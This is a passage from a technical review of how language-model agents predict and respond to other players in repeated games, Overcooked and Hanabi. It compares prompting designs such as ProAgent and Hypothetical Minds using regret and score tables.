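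The researchers ran only Social LM, not Social QA, against these partners. Mistral Large 2's regret was:

| Prompt | Rock, Paper, Scissors | Battle of the Sexes | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.064 | 2.167 | 2.581 |
| Social LM | 0.903 | 2.021 | 2.668 |
| Free reasoning | 1.007 | 0.223 | 2.657 |
| Free reasoning after three worked examples | 0.999 | 0.032 | 0.417 |
| Tabular learner, for comparison | 0.211 | 0.468 | 0.248 |

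In Rock, Paper, Scissors, the prediction step raised the model's performance only slightly above random play. The researchers note that predictions became considerably less accurate with reactive partners, which gave the second stage less useful input. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is always the best response to the partner's next move. But with a copying partner, always cooperating earns 8 points a round and always defecting earns about 5, so a regret near 2.7 is close to that of a player who always defects.

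The worked examples greatly helped Mistral Large 2 in two of the games. The published examples, which are for the Battle of the Sexes, show a prediction of the other player's choice based on the history, the best reply and the points that reply would earn. They demonstrate both stages of a two-stage agent, including the stage that models find hard. They also reveal part of the answer, since one describes a partner that copies the model's last choice. With LLaMA-3 and fixed partners, however, similar examples tripled regret in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

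### Between the estimate and the move

Sobotka and colleagues compared models' internal estimates with their play, which helps to locate the failure. In their repeated games, each player has two actions, A and B, with payoffs drawn at random between 0 and 10. The opponent picks A with a fixed probability, which the model has to infer from up to 30 rounds of history.

The researchers read the model's own estimate of those probabilities with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the numbers recorded inside the model at the last token of the prompt. They trained the probe on 65% of 4,000 games and tested it on a separate 20%.

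The payoff comparison closely resembles the two regret measures. Llama 3.1 70B's own play achieved 34.4% of the possible payoff improvement over random choice. A best response to the probe's estimate would have achieved 96.2% of the remaining improvement. Best responses to the probabilities the models stated in words also beat their own play, so the gap between prediction and play doesn't depend on reading hidden activity.

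The probe may have inferred the opponent's probabilities itself, since a linear predictor that saw only the raw game record did almost as well. Estimating those probabilities takes little more than counting past moves. The payoff comparison holds even so, because the count was available from the prompt and a player who used it would have earned more.

To test whether the internal estimate drives the choice, Sobotka and colleagues shifted the model's activity in the direction that the probe associates with a different opponent. If the estimate controlled the action, the model should have played as it does against that opponent. In the repeated games, its choices moved closer to that pattern in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. The estimate therefore influences the choice only weakly, though the researchers acknowledge that the probe may have found only part of what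 drives the choice.

Some of the lost payoff came from the model's preference for the action called A. Llama 3.1 70B often gave A a probability above 90% when it was the best reply, but gave B a much lower and more variable probability when B was best. The preference for A remained when the researchers listed B first, so the model was responding to the letter rather than the order. Writing the estimate into the prompt made the choices more balanced, which may be a benefit of stating a prediction, even though payoffs did not reliably rise.

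A model can also play well without a good estimate of its opponent. In a harder version, the opponent was one of two types with different payoffs, and the model had to work out which. Probes and direct questions both identified the type poorly, sometimes barely better than chance. Llama 3.1 70B still chose the best response 94% of the time, more often than in versions where the type was easier to identify. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that it may have acted directly on the history and the payoffs, without first deciding which type it faced.

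### Reasoning models without a prediction step

Models trained to reason before answering do much better against fixed partners. Riemer and colleagues tested a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning that its developers trained it on the larger model's reasoning:

| Game, fixed partner | Correct predictions | Actual regret | Attainable regret | Tabular learner's regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
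| Rock, Paper, Scissors | 63.7% | 0.074 | 0.544 | 0.083 |
| Battle of the Sexes | 97.2% | 0.126 | 0.233 | 0.211 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 83.1% | 0.121 | 0.360 | 0.086 |

In Rock, Paper, Scissors, this model played better than it would have by following its own predictions, which reverses the usual gap between prediction and play. An agent that followed those predictions would have lost seven times as much, so adding a prediction step could make this model play much worse.

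Riemer and colleagues call the pattern unique to this model, but it also appears in their results for LLaMA-3 70B. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, LLaMA-3 predicted 39.3% of moves correctly, barely above chance, yet its regret was 0.213 against an attainable 0.911. The prompt's wording may partly explain the weak predictions. The step-by-step version of the prediction question asks what the other player chose and then tells the model to "choose the best action", which could lead it to name a good move instead of the likely one.

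The distilled model also had an easier task in one respect. It saw the games' familiar action names, so it could draw on what it already knew about rock, paper and scissors, while LLaMA-3's main tests used neutral letters. Against reactive partners, the distilled model's regret was only 0.045 in the Battle of the Sexes but 0.906 in Rock, Paper, Scissors, close to random play. Its regret of 4.789 in the Prisoner's Dilemma is hard to reconcile with the published payoffs, under which even the worst play against a copying partner loses about 3 points a round.

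Sobotka and colleagues' tests of newer models support the same conclusion. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned on a scratchpad before answering, stated much more accurate estimates in almost every test and mostly stopped favoring particular letters. Claude's scratchpad often included an estimate of the opponent's strategy, so it was already doing what a two-stage prompt asks for. The researchers did not measure how much these two models could have gained by best responding to their own stated estimates, but they did for GPT-5.4 mini, which they tested without a scratchpad. Best responses would have raised its payoff in 8.5% of two-action games and 28.1% of three-action games.

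*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reasoning models can outplay people at Rock, Paper, Scissors. It compared 411 people with four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.1, in 300-round games against 15 programs with exploitable habits. Some programs usually followed a fixed rule, such as playing the move that beats the other player's last one, while others looked for patterns in the other player's moves and tried to counter them. The frontier models won more often than people did and beat more complex opponents, without an added prediction stage.

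GPT-5 also outperformed human participants in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*. It played 40 rounds against each of three programs that reasoned at different depths about the other player, and it adjusted its own depth of reasoning to match. Neither study gave these reasoning models a separate prediction step, so the results don't show whether one would have improved their play further.

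Wang and colleagues also looked for evidence of opponent modelling in the moves themselves, using an automated search to find short programs that reproduce each player's choices. The best simple program for Gemini 2.5 Pro tracked the opponent in more detail than the best one for people, and it also took account of what other moves would have earned. The researchers point out that the model may not choose its moves the way the program does, but the result is consistent with a model that forecasts the opponent's move and acts on that forecast without being told to.

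## ProAgent in Overcooked: prediction, plan, check and correction

In the cooking game Overcooked, actions are harder to carry out than in Rock, Paper, Scissors, where every move is legal and takes effect at once. A skill such as filling a dish with soup takes several steps, fails if the cook is holding the wrong thing, and may clash with what the other cook is doing. ProAgent, which Zhang and colleagues built in 2023, combines a language model with ordinary code that handles these problems. In its full form, the model analyses the kitchen, predicts the teammate's next skill and chooses its own. The code checks the choice, carries it out and compares the prediction with what the teammate did.

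### One decision from start to finish

Zhang and colleagues show ProAgent's decision at time step 38 of a game in Cramped Room, a small kitchen with one pot. ProAgent controls Player 0, who holds an empty dish. Player 1 holds an onion, and the pot contains a finished soup.

The game stores the kitchen as a grid of symbols. When the researchers gave the grid to GPT-3.5 directly, the model could not work out distances, so ProAgent first translates the state into sentences about what each player holds and what is in each pot. The text also lists the coordinates of the pots and dispensers, but the researchers instruct the model not to use locations. The model therefore has to predict the teammate's next action from what the teammate is holding, and it cannot tell whether a teammate with empty hands is walking towards the onions or the dishes.

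The rest of the prompt contains the rules, the skills and their preconditions, a few worked examples and sometimes a record of recent steps. The model, a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 running at temperature 0, replies in at most 256 tokens. It has to write an analysis, then the teammate's intention, then its own plan, and both the intention and the plan must be skills from the list. At step 38, the last two fields were:

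```
Intention for Player 1: put_onion_in_pot()
Plan for Player 0: fill_dish_with_soup()
```

These fit together well, because Player 1 can't add an onion until Player 0 has emptied the pot.

The prediction and the plan come from a single response. In the notation used earlier, with b_j for the prediction and a_i for the agent's own action, the call is:

`analysis, b_j, a_i ~ LLM(state, memory)`

ProAgent therefore uses a single call with ordered fields, and the model may choose both players' actions before it reaches the prediction. In one of the worked examples, the analysis already states that Player 0 should put an onion in the pot and that Player 1 should pick one up, and the next two fields repeat this as skill names.

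The code then checks the plan. Filling a dish requires a dish in hand and a soup that is cooking or ready. Both conditions are met, so the plan passes. A controller, a path-finding program supplied with the game, turns the skill into moves. Player 0 turns to the pot, interacts with it and is holding the soup by step 40. If the teammate blocks the way, the controller looks for another route. In the version of ProAgent that Goel and colleagues adapted in 2026, the model chooses again only when a skill ends, becomes impossible or times out. Finally, the memory stores the description, the analysis, the prediction and the skill, and later prompts can include the most recent or most similar entries.

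This division of labour leaves it largely to the controller to coordinate two cooks who are both holding onions when there is one empty pot. Soup needs three onions, so both cooks should put theirs in, and their skills don't conflict. They only need to decide who goes first, and predicting that the teammate will put an onion in the pot doesn't decide that. The printed instructions forbid waiting, although waiting appears in the list of skills. When the model has no clear goal, the controller moves at random, which can break a deadlock without any prediction.

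### Correcting a wrong prediction

ProAgent predicts a visible action, so the code can soon compare the prediction with what the teammate did. Zhang and colleagues call this step belief correction, or belief revision in the 2024 version. In their illustration, the model predicts that a teammate, Bob, will pick up a dish, but he picks up an onion.

The preprint describes two ways to record the mistake. The code can replace the prediction in memory with what Bob actually did, or keep it and mark it as wrong so that the model can consider why the prediction failed. The 2024 version keeps both the predictions and the actual behaviour, and adds them to the next prompt when that prompt asks for a prediction.

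Replacing wrong predictions gives the model a clean history of its teammate but removes the record of how often the model has been wrong. After five replacements, the memory looks the same as it would after five correct predictions. Marking the errors keeps that record, but it makes the prompt longer and requires the model to explain its mistakes, which it may not do well. Either method is better than leaving a wrong prediction in the memory, where the model could treat it as evidence about the teammate in later prompts.

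Unlike a prediction, correction can also add information to the prompt by recording what the teammate did earlier, if the prompt would otherwise omit it. ProAgent's prompts would usually omit this record, since they included at most one previous step in the main experiments. How much correction helps is unknown, because Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the predictions were right or how the agent scored with and without correction.

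### Checking the plan

GPT-3.5 sometimes chose skills it couldn't perform, such as picking up an onion while holding a dish. When ProAgent's code rejects such a plan, it prompts the model to explain the failure. In the full procedure, this takes three calls, in which the model goes through the preconditions one by one, double-checks its answer and states the error. Another call then produces a new plan, with the explanation included in the prompt. A legal plan takes one call, while a rejected plan requires five in total, or more if the new plan is also illegal. Zhang and colleagues found that a single explanation call was usually enough, which reduces the total to three.

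The double-check can catch mistakes. In one printed case, the cook is holding a dish, but the model's first explanation marks the empty-hand condition as true, and the second corrects it. Still, the code has already found the plan illegal, so it could probably identify the failed condition itself. The preconditions that Zhang and colleagues print as program code include error messages for this purpose, and returning one would make the explanatory calls unnecessary.

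The agent gives its prediction and its plan in the same response, so every new plan comes with a new prediction. The researchers describe this as an indirect way of correcting beliefs about the teammate. But the only new information in the prompt is the reason the agent's own plan failed, which is usually little help in predicting what the teammate will do.

The check also covers only whether a skill is legal. If the pot needs one more onion, a plan to fetch one passes even if the model has just predicted that its teammate will do the same. ProAgent does not test whether the plan suits the prediction, and models often failed to choose a move that suited their prediction in Rock, Paper, Scissors.

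Without verification, ProAgent's success rate over 100 steps fell to 20%. Zhang and colleagues don't define success or give the rate with verification, so the size of the drop is unclear. Part of the drop may come from repetition. A failed skill leaves the cook holding the same object, so at temperature 0 one illegal plan could recur for many steps.

### The main results did not require a prediction

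ProAgent has three levels of prompt. With the first, the model writes only a plan; with the second, an analysis and a plan; and with the third, an analysis, a prediction and a plan. According to the 2024 version and the notes published with the code, the main experiments used the second level. ProAgent's best-known scores therefore come from single-stage prompting with free reasoning. The model's output had no prediction field, so the code had no stated prediction to correct.

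The model may still have predicted its teammate's action in the analysis. The preprint's prompt template has no prediction field in the required answer, but its sample analysis includes a guess about what both players will do. The main experiments therefore show how well a language model with this surrounding code can cooperate, but not what requiring a prediction adds.

Zhang and colleagues ran these experiments between June and August 2023 on the five standard layouts. ProAgent's teammates were five agents trained by reinforcement learning. The simplest learned by playing with copies of itself (self-play). The others were trained with population-based training (PBT), fictitious co-play (FCP), maximum-entropy population-based training (MEP) and cooperative open-ended learning (COLE), which use more varied training partners or objectives. Each agent played with each of the others from both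 starting positions. The preprint gives ten games per pairing and the published version gives five, but the scores are identical.

| Layout | Position | ProAgent | Best trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Player 0 | 197.3 | 196.3 (FCP) |
| | Player 1 | 194.2 | 196.0 (FCP) |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Player 0 | 228.7 | 201.3 (COLE) |
| | Player 1 | 229.8 | 184.0 (MEP) |
| Coordination Ring | Player 0 | 175.3 | 168.8 (COLE) |
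| | Player 1 | 183.0 | 159.3 (MEP) |
| Forced Coordination | Player 0 | 49.7 | 44.7 (FCP) |
| | Player 1 | 31.0 | 61.7 (PBT) |
| Counter Circuit | Player 0 | 126.3 | 95.5 (COLE) |
| | Player 1 | 128.5 | 100.8 (COLE) |

Averaged over the ten rows, ProAgent scored 154 points and COLE, the best trained agent overall, scored 130. Most of the difference comes from the Asymmetric Advantages and Counter Circuit layouts. The comparison may slightly understate ProAgent's lead, because each trained agent had ProAgent as one of its five teammates, while ProAgent never played with itself. ProAgent was not trained on the game, but its prompt contained a lot of handwritten advice on how to play.

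The researchers also paired the agents with human proxies, which are programs trained to imitate recorded human players. ProAgent scored highest in four of the five layouts, and its average score was more than 10% higher than COLE's. Its starting position made little difference to its results, while the trained agents often did much worse from one position than the other. No people took part in these games, so the results depend on how well the proxies imitate people.

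A later comparison supports ProAgent's larger leads but not its smaller ones. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used ProAgent as a baseline on the same layouts. ProAgent again did far better than the trained agents in Asymmetric Advantages and Counter Circuit, but in Coordination Ring it was about a point behind the best trained agent from either position.

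For Co-π-tree, the agent these researchers propose, a language model writes two decision trees before the game. One predicts the teammate's action, and the other uses that prediction to choose the agent's own. The model revises both trees after practice games. During play the trees run as ordinary code, which cut the delay by 97.1% compared with agents that call a model as they play. Co-π-tree outscored ProAgent in every row of the table, but the two agents differ in too many ways for that result to measure the value of predicting.

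### Why Forced Coordination went badly

In Forced Coordination, a counter separates the players. One side has the onions and dishes, and the other has the pots and the serving area. As Player 1, ProAgent scored 31 points, or about one and a half soups in 400 steps, while PBT averaged about three soups. ProAgent came fifth of the six agents, narrowly ahead of self-play.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to conventions that the trained agents had learned. The two players can exchange objects at three places on the counter. Pairs of FCP agents always passed onions across the first and dishes across the third, while pairs of MEP agents used only the first. ProAgent had not learned these conventions, and its FCP partner would stop putting onions in the pots for no apparent reason.

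ProAgent's skills may also have made it hard to adapt. In the printed prompt, the model can choose to put an object on a counter but can't specify which place to use. Even if it had worked out that its teammate expected onions at the first place, it could not have planned to put them there without a more detailed list of skills.

The weakness has persisted in later agents. In the 2026 comparison, ProAgent scored 33.3 as Player 1 and Co-π-tree 35.6, against 61.3 for PBT. *CausalPlan* (2025), which uses estimates of cause and effect to refine the actions that ProAgent's planner proposes, scored 34.5. The three language-model agents choose actions in very different ways, so their similar scores suggest that the difficulty lies partly in the teammates or in the skills the agents share.

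### How much the prediction contributed

Zhang and colleagues compared the three levels of prompt in an ablation in Cramped Room:

| The model writes | Score | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 100 | |
| Analysis and plan | 184 | 84 |
| Analysis, prediction and plan | 204 | 20 |

Analysis accounts for about four-fifths of the total gain. Adding the prediction was worth 20 points, or one more soup per game.

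That may be a real improvement, but the evidence for it is weak. The researchers don't report the number of games, the spread of the scores or which teammate they used. Every game's score is a multiple of 20, so averages of 184 and 204 require at least five games each, and there may have been only five. In the main experiments, the prompt with analysis and no prediction averaged 197.3 and 194.2 in the same layout, 10 to 13 points above its score in the ablation. If a different teammate or ordinary variation can change the score that much, a 20-point difference is not very large.

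The comparison avoids the common problem of giving one version much more computation, because the prediction field adds only the name of a skill. The request for a prediction could still have changed the analysis that comes before it, for example by making the model think more about its teammate. The researchers also don't state whether the version that scored 204 used belief correction. If it did, part of the gain could come from the record of the teammate's past behaviour.

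A fourth version, with a prediction but no analysis, would have shown whether the prediction helps alone or only after the model has described the kitchen. The choice of layout also matters, because FCP scored almost the same as ProAgent in Cramped Room, which suggests little was left to gain there. Players rely on each other much more in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, so a prediction might be more useful there, or the limited skills might prevent ProAgent from using it.

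### Separate calls in LLM-Coordination

Agashe and colleagues built an agent that can use separate model calls to reason about its partner and check its own answer. They tested it in four cooperative games: Overcooked, Hanabi and the two pursuit games where reasoning about the partner led to more escapes and quicker captures. The Hanabi tests provide the clearest ablation of both calls.

In Hanabi, two players together build five coloured stacks of cards, each numbered from 1 to 5. Each player sees the partner's cards but not their own. Players can use a limited supply of tokens to give hints about the colour or number of the partner's cards. A correctly played card scores a point, up to 25, and a wrong one loses the team one of its three lives. A good player has to work out why the partner gave a particular hint, so reasoning about the partner should matter more than in Overcooked, where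 both players can see everything.

On each turn, the first call explains the partner's last action and what it was meant to communicate. The second call chooses an action, and the third checks that the action follows the rules and won't end the game immediately. The first call interprets a past action instead of predicting the next one, so the agent only loosely counts as two-stage here. The first call also recommends which hint to give, so it partly chooses the action.

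| GPT-4-turbo's calls | Average score | Games in which it lost all three lives |
|---|---|---|
| Partner reasoning, action and check | 13.33 | 0% |
| Action and check | 10.33 | 0% |
| Action only | 4.33 | 100% |

Checking added six points and partner reasoning added three. The check helps even more under the rules in the agent's prompt, which give a team no points if it loses all its lives. The reported scores evidently count the cards played before that happened. As with ProAgent, one combination went untested. The researchers didn't try partner reasoning without the check, so we don't know how much partner reasoning would help an agent that often makes fatal mistakes.

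Even with all three calls, GPT-4-turbo scored far below agents trained on Hanabi, which score about 24 with copies of themselves, but it was better at playing with unfamiliar partners. When Agashe and colleagues paired it with an unfamiliar trained agent, it averaged 15 points over three games, slightly more than with its own copy. SAD, a trained agent, fell from 23.66 with its copy to 11.33 with the same unfamiliar partner.

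In Overcooked, the agent uses one call, which returns a brief explanation and an action. Like the main version of ProAgent, it reasons freely but doesn't have to predict its partner. Its prompt is more detailed in other respects, giving the distance from each player to every object and listing the available actions, including waiting, moving away and placing an onion on a particular shared counter. Code removes impossible actions from the list before the model chooses, so a separate check is much less necessary.

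Agashe and colleagues tested GPT-4-turbo with a copy of itself and with human proxies. The scores with proxies are for the two starting positions, and the last column shows a reinforcement-learning agent trained to play with a human proxy:

| Layout | GPT-4-turbo with a copy | Best trained agent with a copy | GPT-4-turbo with a human proxy | Trained agent with a human proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
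| Cramped Room | 173.3 | 216.9 | 160 / 160 | 156.4 / 163.9 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 260.0 | 190.1 | 180 / 200 | 72.6 / 178.8 |
| Coordination Ring | 140.0 | 190.8 | 160 / 140 | 126.4 / 129.8 |
| Forced Coordination | 180.0 | 169.5 | 120 / 80 | 58.9 / 76.9 |
| Counter Circuit | 160.0 | 140.1 | 140 / 100 | 69.5 / 57.6 |

When paired with human proxies, GPT-4-turbo beat this trained agent in nine of ten cases, but it played only one game in each because of time and cost. Another trained agent, hidden-utility self-play, did better than GPT-4-turbo in four of the six cases with published scores and tied or nearly tied in a fifth. The prompt also states that the two players have agreed on certain conventions. A copy that receives the same prompt can follow them, but a human proxy isn't given them, so scores with a copy partly reflect conventions set in advance.

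GPT-4-turbo's good results in Forced Coordination are consistent with the idea that a detailed list of actions helps, since the list let the model choose where to leave an object. They aren't strong evidence, because the model and the partners also differed from ProAgent's. In the same setup, GPT-3.5-turbo paired with a copy of itself scored 66.6 in that layout and 33.3 in Cramped Room. ProAgent used an earlier GPT-3.5 and averaged almost 200 in Cramped Room, but its trained teammates could make up for its mistakes by delivering many of the soups themselves, which a copy of a weak model could not do.

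### Testing prediction apart from planning

Agashe and colleagues tested separately whether an agent understands its environment, judges its partner correctly and chooses a good action, because a game score doesn't show which of these went wrong. They wrote three multiple-choice questions for each of 66 difficult situations, 28 from Hanabi, 25 from Overcooked and 13 from the pursuit games. One question is about the environment, such as how many onions a pot still needs, another is about the partner, and the third is about the agent's best next action.

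GPT-4-turbo, the best model overall, answered more than 80% of the environment questions correctly and did well on the questions about the partner, but got less than 40% of the planning questions right. Some open models did worse than random guessing at planning. This resembles the results in simpler games, where models could often predict the other player but didn't choose the best reply.

However, the questions don't cleanly separate prediction from planning. In Overcooked and the pursuit games, the partner question is about what the partner intends to do next. In Hanabi, it is about either which hint to give the partner or what to infer from the partner's last action. The possible answers to the second version are the player's own moves, such as playing a particular card. So in 28 of the 66 situations, the question about the partner is partly about what the player should do.

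In the printed Overcooked example, Alice holds an onion, Bob's hands are empty, and the pot has one onion. The model has to choose Bob's intention from 13 actions without any record of what Bob has done before, so it can't learn how he plays. It can only infer what a sensible cook would do, which doesn't help with a teammate who follows an unusual convention, as ProAgent's teammate did in Forced Coordination.

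The researchers also compared four models' answers with their game scores. In Overcooked, scores correlated strongly with understanding the environment and moderately with reasoning about the partner. In Hanabi, both correlations were strong. This fits the researchers' decision to use partner reasoning in Hanabi but not in Overcooked, though four models are too few to establish the difference. The correlations also can't show whether giving a model a correct prediction would improve its plan. Researchers could test this with the same 66 situations by adding the right answer about the partner to the planning question and measuring how many more plans the model gets right.

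## Hypothetical Minds: testing several guesses about a partner's strategy

*Hypothetical Minds* (Cross, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that keeps several explanations of another player's behavior at once and scores each by how well it predicts what that player does. For example, a player who has chosen Rock twice in a row may always choose Rock, may be reacting to an opponent who keeps choosing Scissors, or may be about to switch. A single prediction, such as "Rock", doesn't distinguish between these explanations or show that the next round could go differently. If a model also writes down one explanation, it may choose the wrong one and interpret later moves to fit it.

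### How the agent scores its guesses

The agent plays in Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent games that comes with ready-made opponents and partners. In one of these games, Running With Scissors, two players walk around a map collecting yellow, purple and blue items, which stand for rock, paper and scissors. When one player zaps the other, they duel, and the payoff depends on the proportions of each item they carry. A player with five paper items, one rock and one scissors wins about 3.3 points from a player with five rock items, one paper and one scissors. Neither player can see the other's items.

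After each duel, the agent goes through five steps:

1. The language model works out what the opponent probably played, using the agent's own items and the payoff.
2. The code compares that with what each hypothesis predicted and updates the hypothesis's score.
3. The model writes a new hypothesis about the opponent's strategy, such as "always plays scissors". It sees the full history and the best earlier hypotheses, which it can refine or repeat.
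4. The model predicts the opponent's next play under each of the five best hypotheses and under the newest one.
5. The model chooses what to collect in order to beat the predicted play.

Another call turns that choice into movement commands, and a path-finding program carries them out. The first step is a weak point because the agent scores its hypotheses against its own inference about the last duel. If that inference is wrong, a bad hypothesis can gain points.

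Each hypothesis starts with a score V of 0. A correct prediction gives a reward r of 1, a wrong one gives −1, and the score moves 30% of the way towards the reward:

`V ← V + 0.3 × (r − V)`

A hypothesis counts as validated when its score reaches 0.7. The following invented game shows the rule at work against an opponent who always plays whatever would have beaten the agent's last move. The three right-hand columns give each hypothesis's score after the round:

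| Round | Agent's last move | Opponent plays | "Always Rock" | "Always Scissors" | "Beats my last move" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scissors | Rock | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | Paper | Scissors | −0.09 | 0.09 | 0.51 |
| 3 | Paper | Scissors | −0.36 | 0.36 | 0.66 |
| 4 | Rock | Paper | −0.55 | −0.05 | 0.76 |

After one round, "Always Rock" is tied with the correct hypothesis, and an agent that kept only one of them could easily have kept the wrong one. By round 4, the correct hypothesis has passed the threshold, which takes at least four correct predictions.

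A hypothesis loses validated status much faster than it gains it. One wrong prediction would lower the correct hypothesis from 0.76 to 0.23, and even a perfect score of 1 would fall to 0.4. This makes it hard for a correct hypothesis to stay validated when the partner sometimes deviates from its own strategy. A hypothesis that is right with probability p averages a score of 2p − 1 in the long run, so it has to be right 85% of the time to average 0.7. If a partner departs from its strategy in one round out of five, even a perfect description of that strategy averages only 0.6.

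Until some hypothesis reaches the threshold, the agent by default plans from the newest one instead of the highest-scoring one. In the example, it could have planned round 4 from a new, untested hypothesis while one with three correct predictions had a score of 0.66. The effect may be small in practice, since the model is given the best hypotheses when it writes a new one and can repeat the top one.

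Cross and colleagues describe the method as an approximation of Bayesian inference in natural language. The agent keeps alternative hypotheses between rounds, but their scores aren't probabilities, and it plans from one hypothesis at a time. It can't, for instance, respond to two equally likely explanations by choosing a safe move. The agent in *Probabilistic Modeling of Intentions in Socially Intelligent LLM Agents* (2025) instead keeps a probability for each of three to five possible partner intentions, updates them by Bayes' rule and takes its confidence into account when it acts. Goel and colleagues use Hypothetical Minds as a baseline for their own agent, which replaces the written hypotheses with a statistical tracker.

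Until a hypothesis is validated, the five steps take eight model calls: one to infer the last play, one to write a hypothesis and six to make predictions. After that they take two, because the model makes a prediction only from the validated hypothesis and chooses its reply in the same call. With GPT-4, 1,000 steps of Running With Scissors cost about $10 and took 45 minutes.

### Results in competitive, cooperative and mixed-motive games

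Cross and colleagues compared Hypothetical Minds with three other GPT-4 agents that had no separate partner model. ReAct reasons and then chooses its movements. Its prompt includes an instruction to consider the other players' strategies, so it is single-stage prompting with free reasoning. Reflexion adds a review of how each plan turned out. PlanReAct writes a high-level plan before choosing movements, which makes it the closest match to Hypothetical Minds. The researchers also included OPRE, a reinforcement-learning agent that learns a set of responses to other players' behaviour.

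They ran five episodes in each of 30 scenarios, which differ in how the other players behave. These are the average rewards over the scenarios in each game:

| Game | Hypothetical Minds | PlanReAct | Reflexion | ReAct | OPRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running With Scissors, two players | 44.9 | 12.8 | 16.7 | 8.2 | 0.0 |
| Running With Scissors, eight players | 14.3 | −2.2 | 2.7 | −1.9 | 0.3 |
| Collaborative Cooking | 518.0 | 383.7 | 364.5 | 287.8 | 40.0 |
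| Prisoner's Dilemma | 40.8 | 37.8 | 37.7 | 39.2 | 48.8 |

Hypothetical Minds has its largest lead against opponents who never change their strategy. Against one who always played paper, it averaged 59.6 points, compared with 13.2 for the best baseline. Many models in Riemer and colleagues' experiments could predict such opponents but didn't exploit them. Against the opponent from the worked example, who plays whatever beats the last move, Hypothetical Minds scored 23.2 and PlanReAct 21.1, with standard errors of about 5, so writing a plan first seems to have been nearly enough without scoring any hypotheses.

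With eight players, the agent keeps a separate set of hypotheses for each opponent and looks for opponents it expects to beat. It had the highest average reward in six of the eight scenarios. It lost points when two-thirds of the opponents played scissors and the rest switched to paper, largely because of one very bad episode in which the minority exploited it.

Collaborative Cooking is a version of the Asymmetric Advantages kitchen with tomato soup. Each player can make soup alone, but a pair does better if each player takes the jobs closest to their side. With a skilled partner, Hypothetical Minds scored 628 and PlanReAct 403. With a partner who never moved, Hypothetical Minds' lead over the best baseline shrank to 29 points (427 against 398). This is consistent with the gain coming from adapting to the partner, since a partner who does nothing gives the agent little to adapt to.

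However, the cooking comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the partner model. Cross and colleagues write that high-level planning is the only difference between PlanReAct and Hypothetical Minds, but in this game they also gave Hypothetical Minds the review step from Reflexion, which stops it from repeating failed actions. PlanReAct lacked that step, and Reflexion had it but didn't plan. The right comparison would have been an agent with both planning and review but no partner model.

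In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Hypothetical Minds beat ReAct by an average of only 1.6 points. It cost $10 an episode in Running With Scissors, compared with $6 for ReAct, and took three times as long. Results in the Prisoner's Dilemma varied widely by partner. With tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, Hypothetical Minds earned 52.5 points and ReAct 35.8, because Hypothetical Minds cooperated more consistently and forgave occasional defections. With a partner who cooperated for a while and then defected, Hypothetical Minds earned 20.9, the lowest of the four language-model agents.

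OPRE did better overall in this game. Simple fixed policies can earn a lot in the Prisoner's Dilemma without identifying the partner's strategy. Cross and colleagues also suspect that OPRE collects items more efficiently. GPT-4 often crossed the map for items even when there were some nearby.

### What the scoring contributes

Cross and colleagues compared Hypothetical Minds with two-stage agents that write one hypothesis and act on it. They tested two of these in Running With Scissors. One wrote the hypothesis, prediction and plan in a single call, and the other used separate calls, which consistently worked better. Scoring the hypotheses improved the results again, and letting the model refine its best hypotheses helped most against the opponent who beats the last move. Both versions with scoring averaged more than 10 points in every scenario. GPT-4 sometimes found the right hypothesis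 without scoring, but not reliably.

The largest improvement came when the agent kept some earlier hypotheses instead of using only its latest one. Keeping more than three added little, and keeping more than five may have made play worse. Episodes that cost more than $10 also tended to have lower rewards, but the extra calls didn't necessarily cause this, because an agent that fails to validate a hypothesis keeps making eight calls a round while it plays badly.

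Another variant removed the partner model but kept the scoring. The language model wrote strategies for itself and scored them by the rewards they earned or would have earned. This variant did very well against opponents who adapted but struggled against those who always made the same choice. In one example from the paper, against an opponent who only plays rock, it advised watching for patterns, adding some randomness and staying flexible, but did not tell the agent to play paper. Asking the language model what the opponent is doing gives it a much narrower question than asking how to play.

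Cross and colleagues also found that rewards were near zero or negative while the agent was gathering information and high after it had validated a hypothesis. Part of that rise is expected from the validation rule, since a hypothesis usually crosses the threshold after a run of correct predictions. But the agent kept winning afterwards, which it would not have done if it had just been lucky or had ignored its own predictions.

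### A retest without the map

*Solving Repeated Games with Large Language Model* (Liu, Zhang and Wen, 2026) tests the same scoring rule with GPT-4o in ordinary repeated games, where players simply name their moves. The baseline is a single prompt that gives the history and asks the model to reason about its next move. In the Battle of the Sexes, players coordinated considerably more often when the agent used scored hypotheses. The hypotheses also improved play in Rock, Paper, Scissors, though less consistently against opponents who kept changing their moves. The paper reports that the agent often predicted these opponents accurately but still failed to adjust its play.

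In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the single prompt did better than Hypothetical Minds against several partners, including one that never forgives a defection. Against tit-for-tat, Hypothetical Minds defected in the opening round, and both players then kept defecting. In Liu and colleagues' ten-round version, a player who always defects against tit-for-tat earns 28 points, while one who always cooperates earns 54. A better prediction wouldn't have helped, because defecting is the best reply to either move in a single round.

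This result is the opposite of what Cross and colleagues found with tit-for-tat. The two studies used different models, payoffs and game lengths. A hypothesis takes at least four rounds to validate, so a ten-round game leaves little time to benefit from it. It may also matter that Cross and colleagues' agent saw the whole history when choosing a strategy, which leaves the model free to cooperate even when defecting would score higher in the next round.

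As a remedy, Liu and colleagues add a step in which the model reviews its past moves and revises its strategy. The new agent escaped the cycle with tit-for-tat and scored highest in most of their tests. Their formula for regret can't fully explain this, because it compares each move with the best reply to the partner's move in that round and so always counts cooperation as a mistake. The return to cooperation probably came from the model's own reasoning during the review.

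### DTPAgent: simulating what the partner might do

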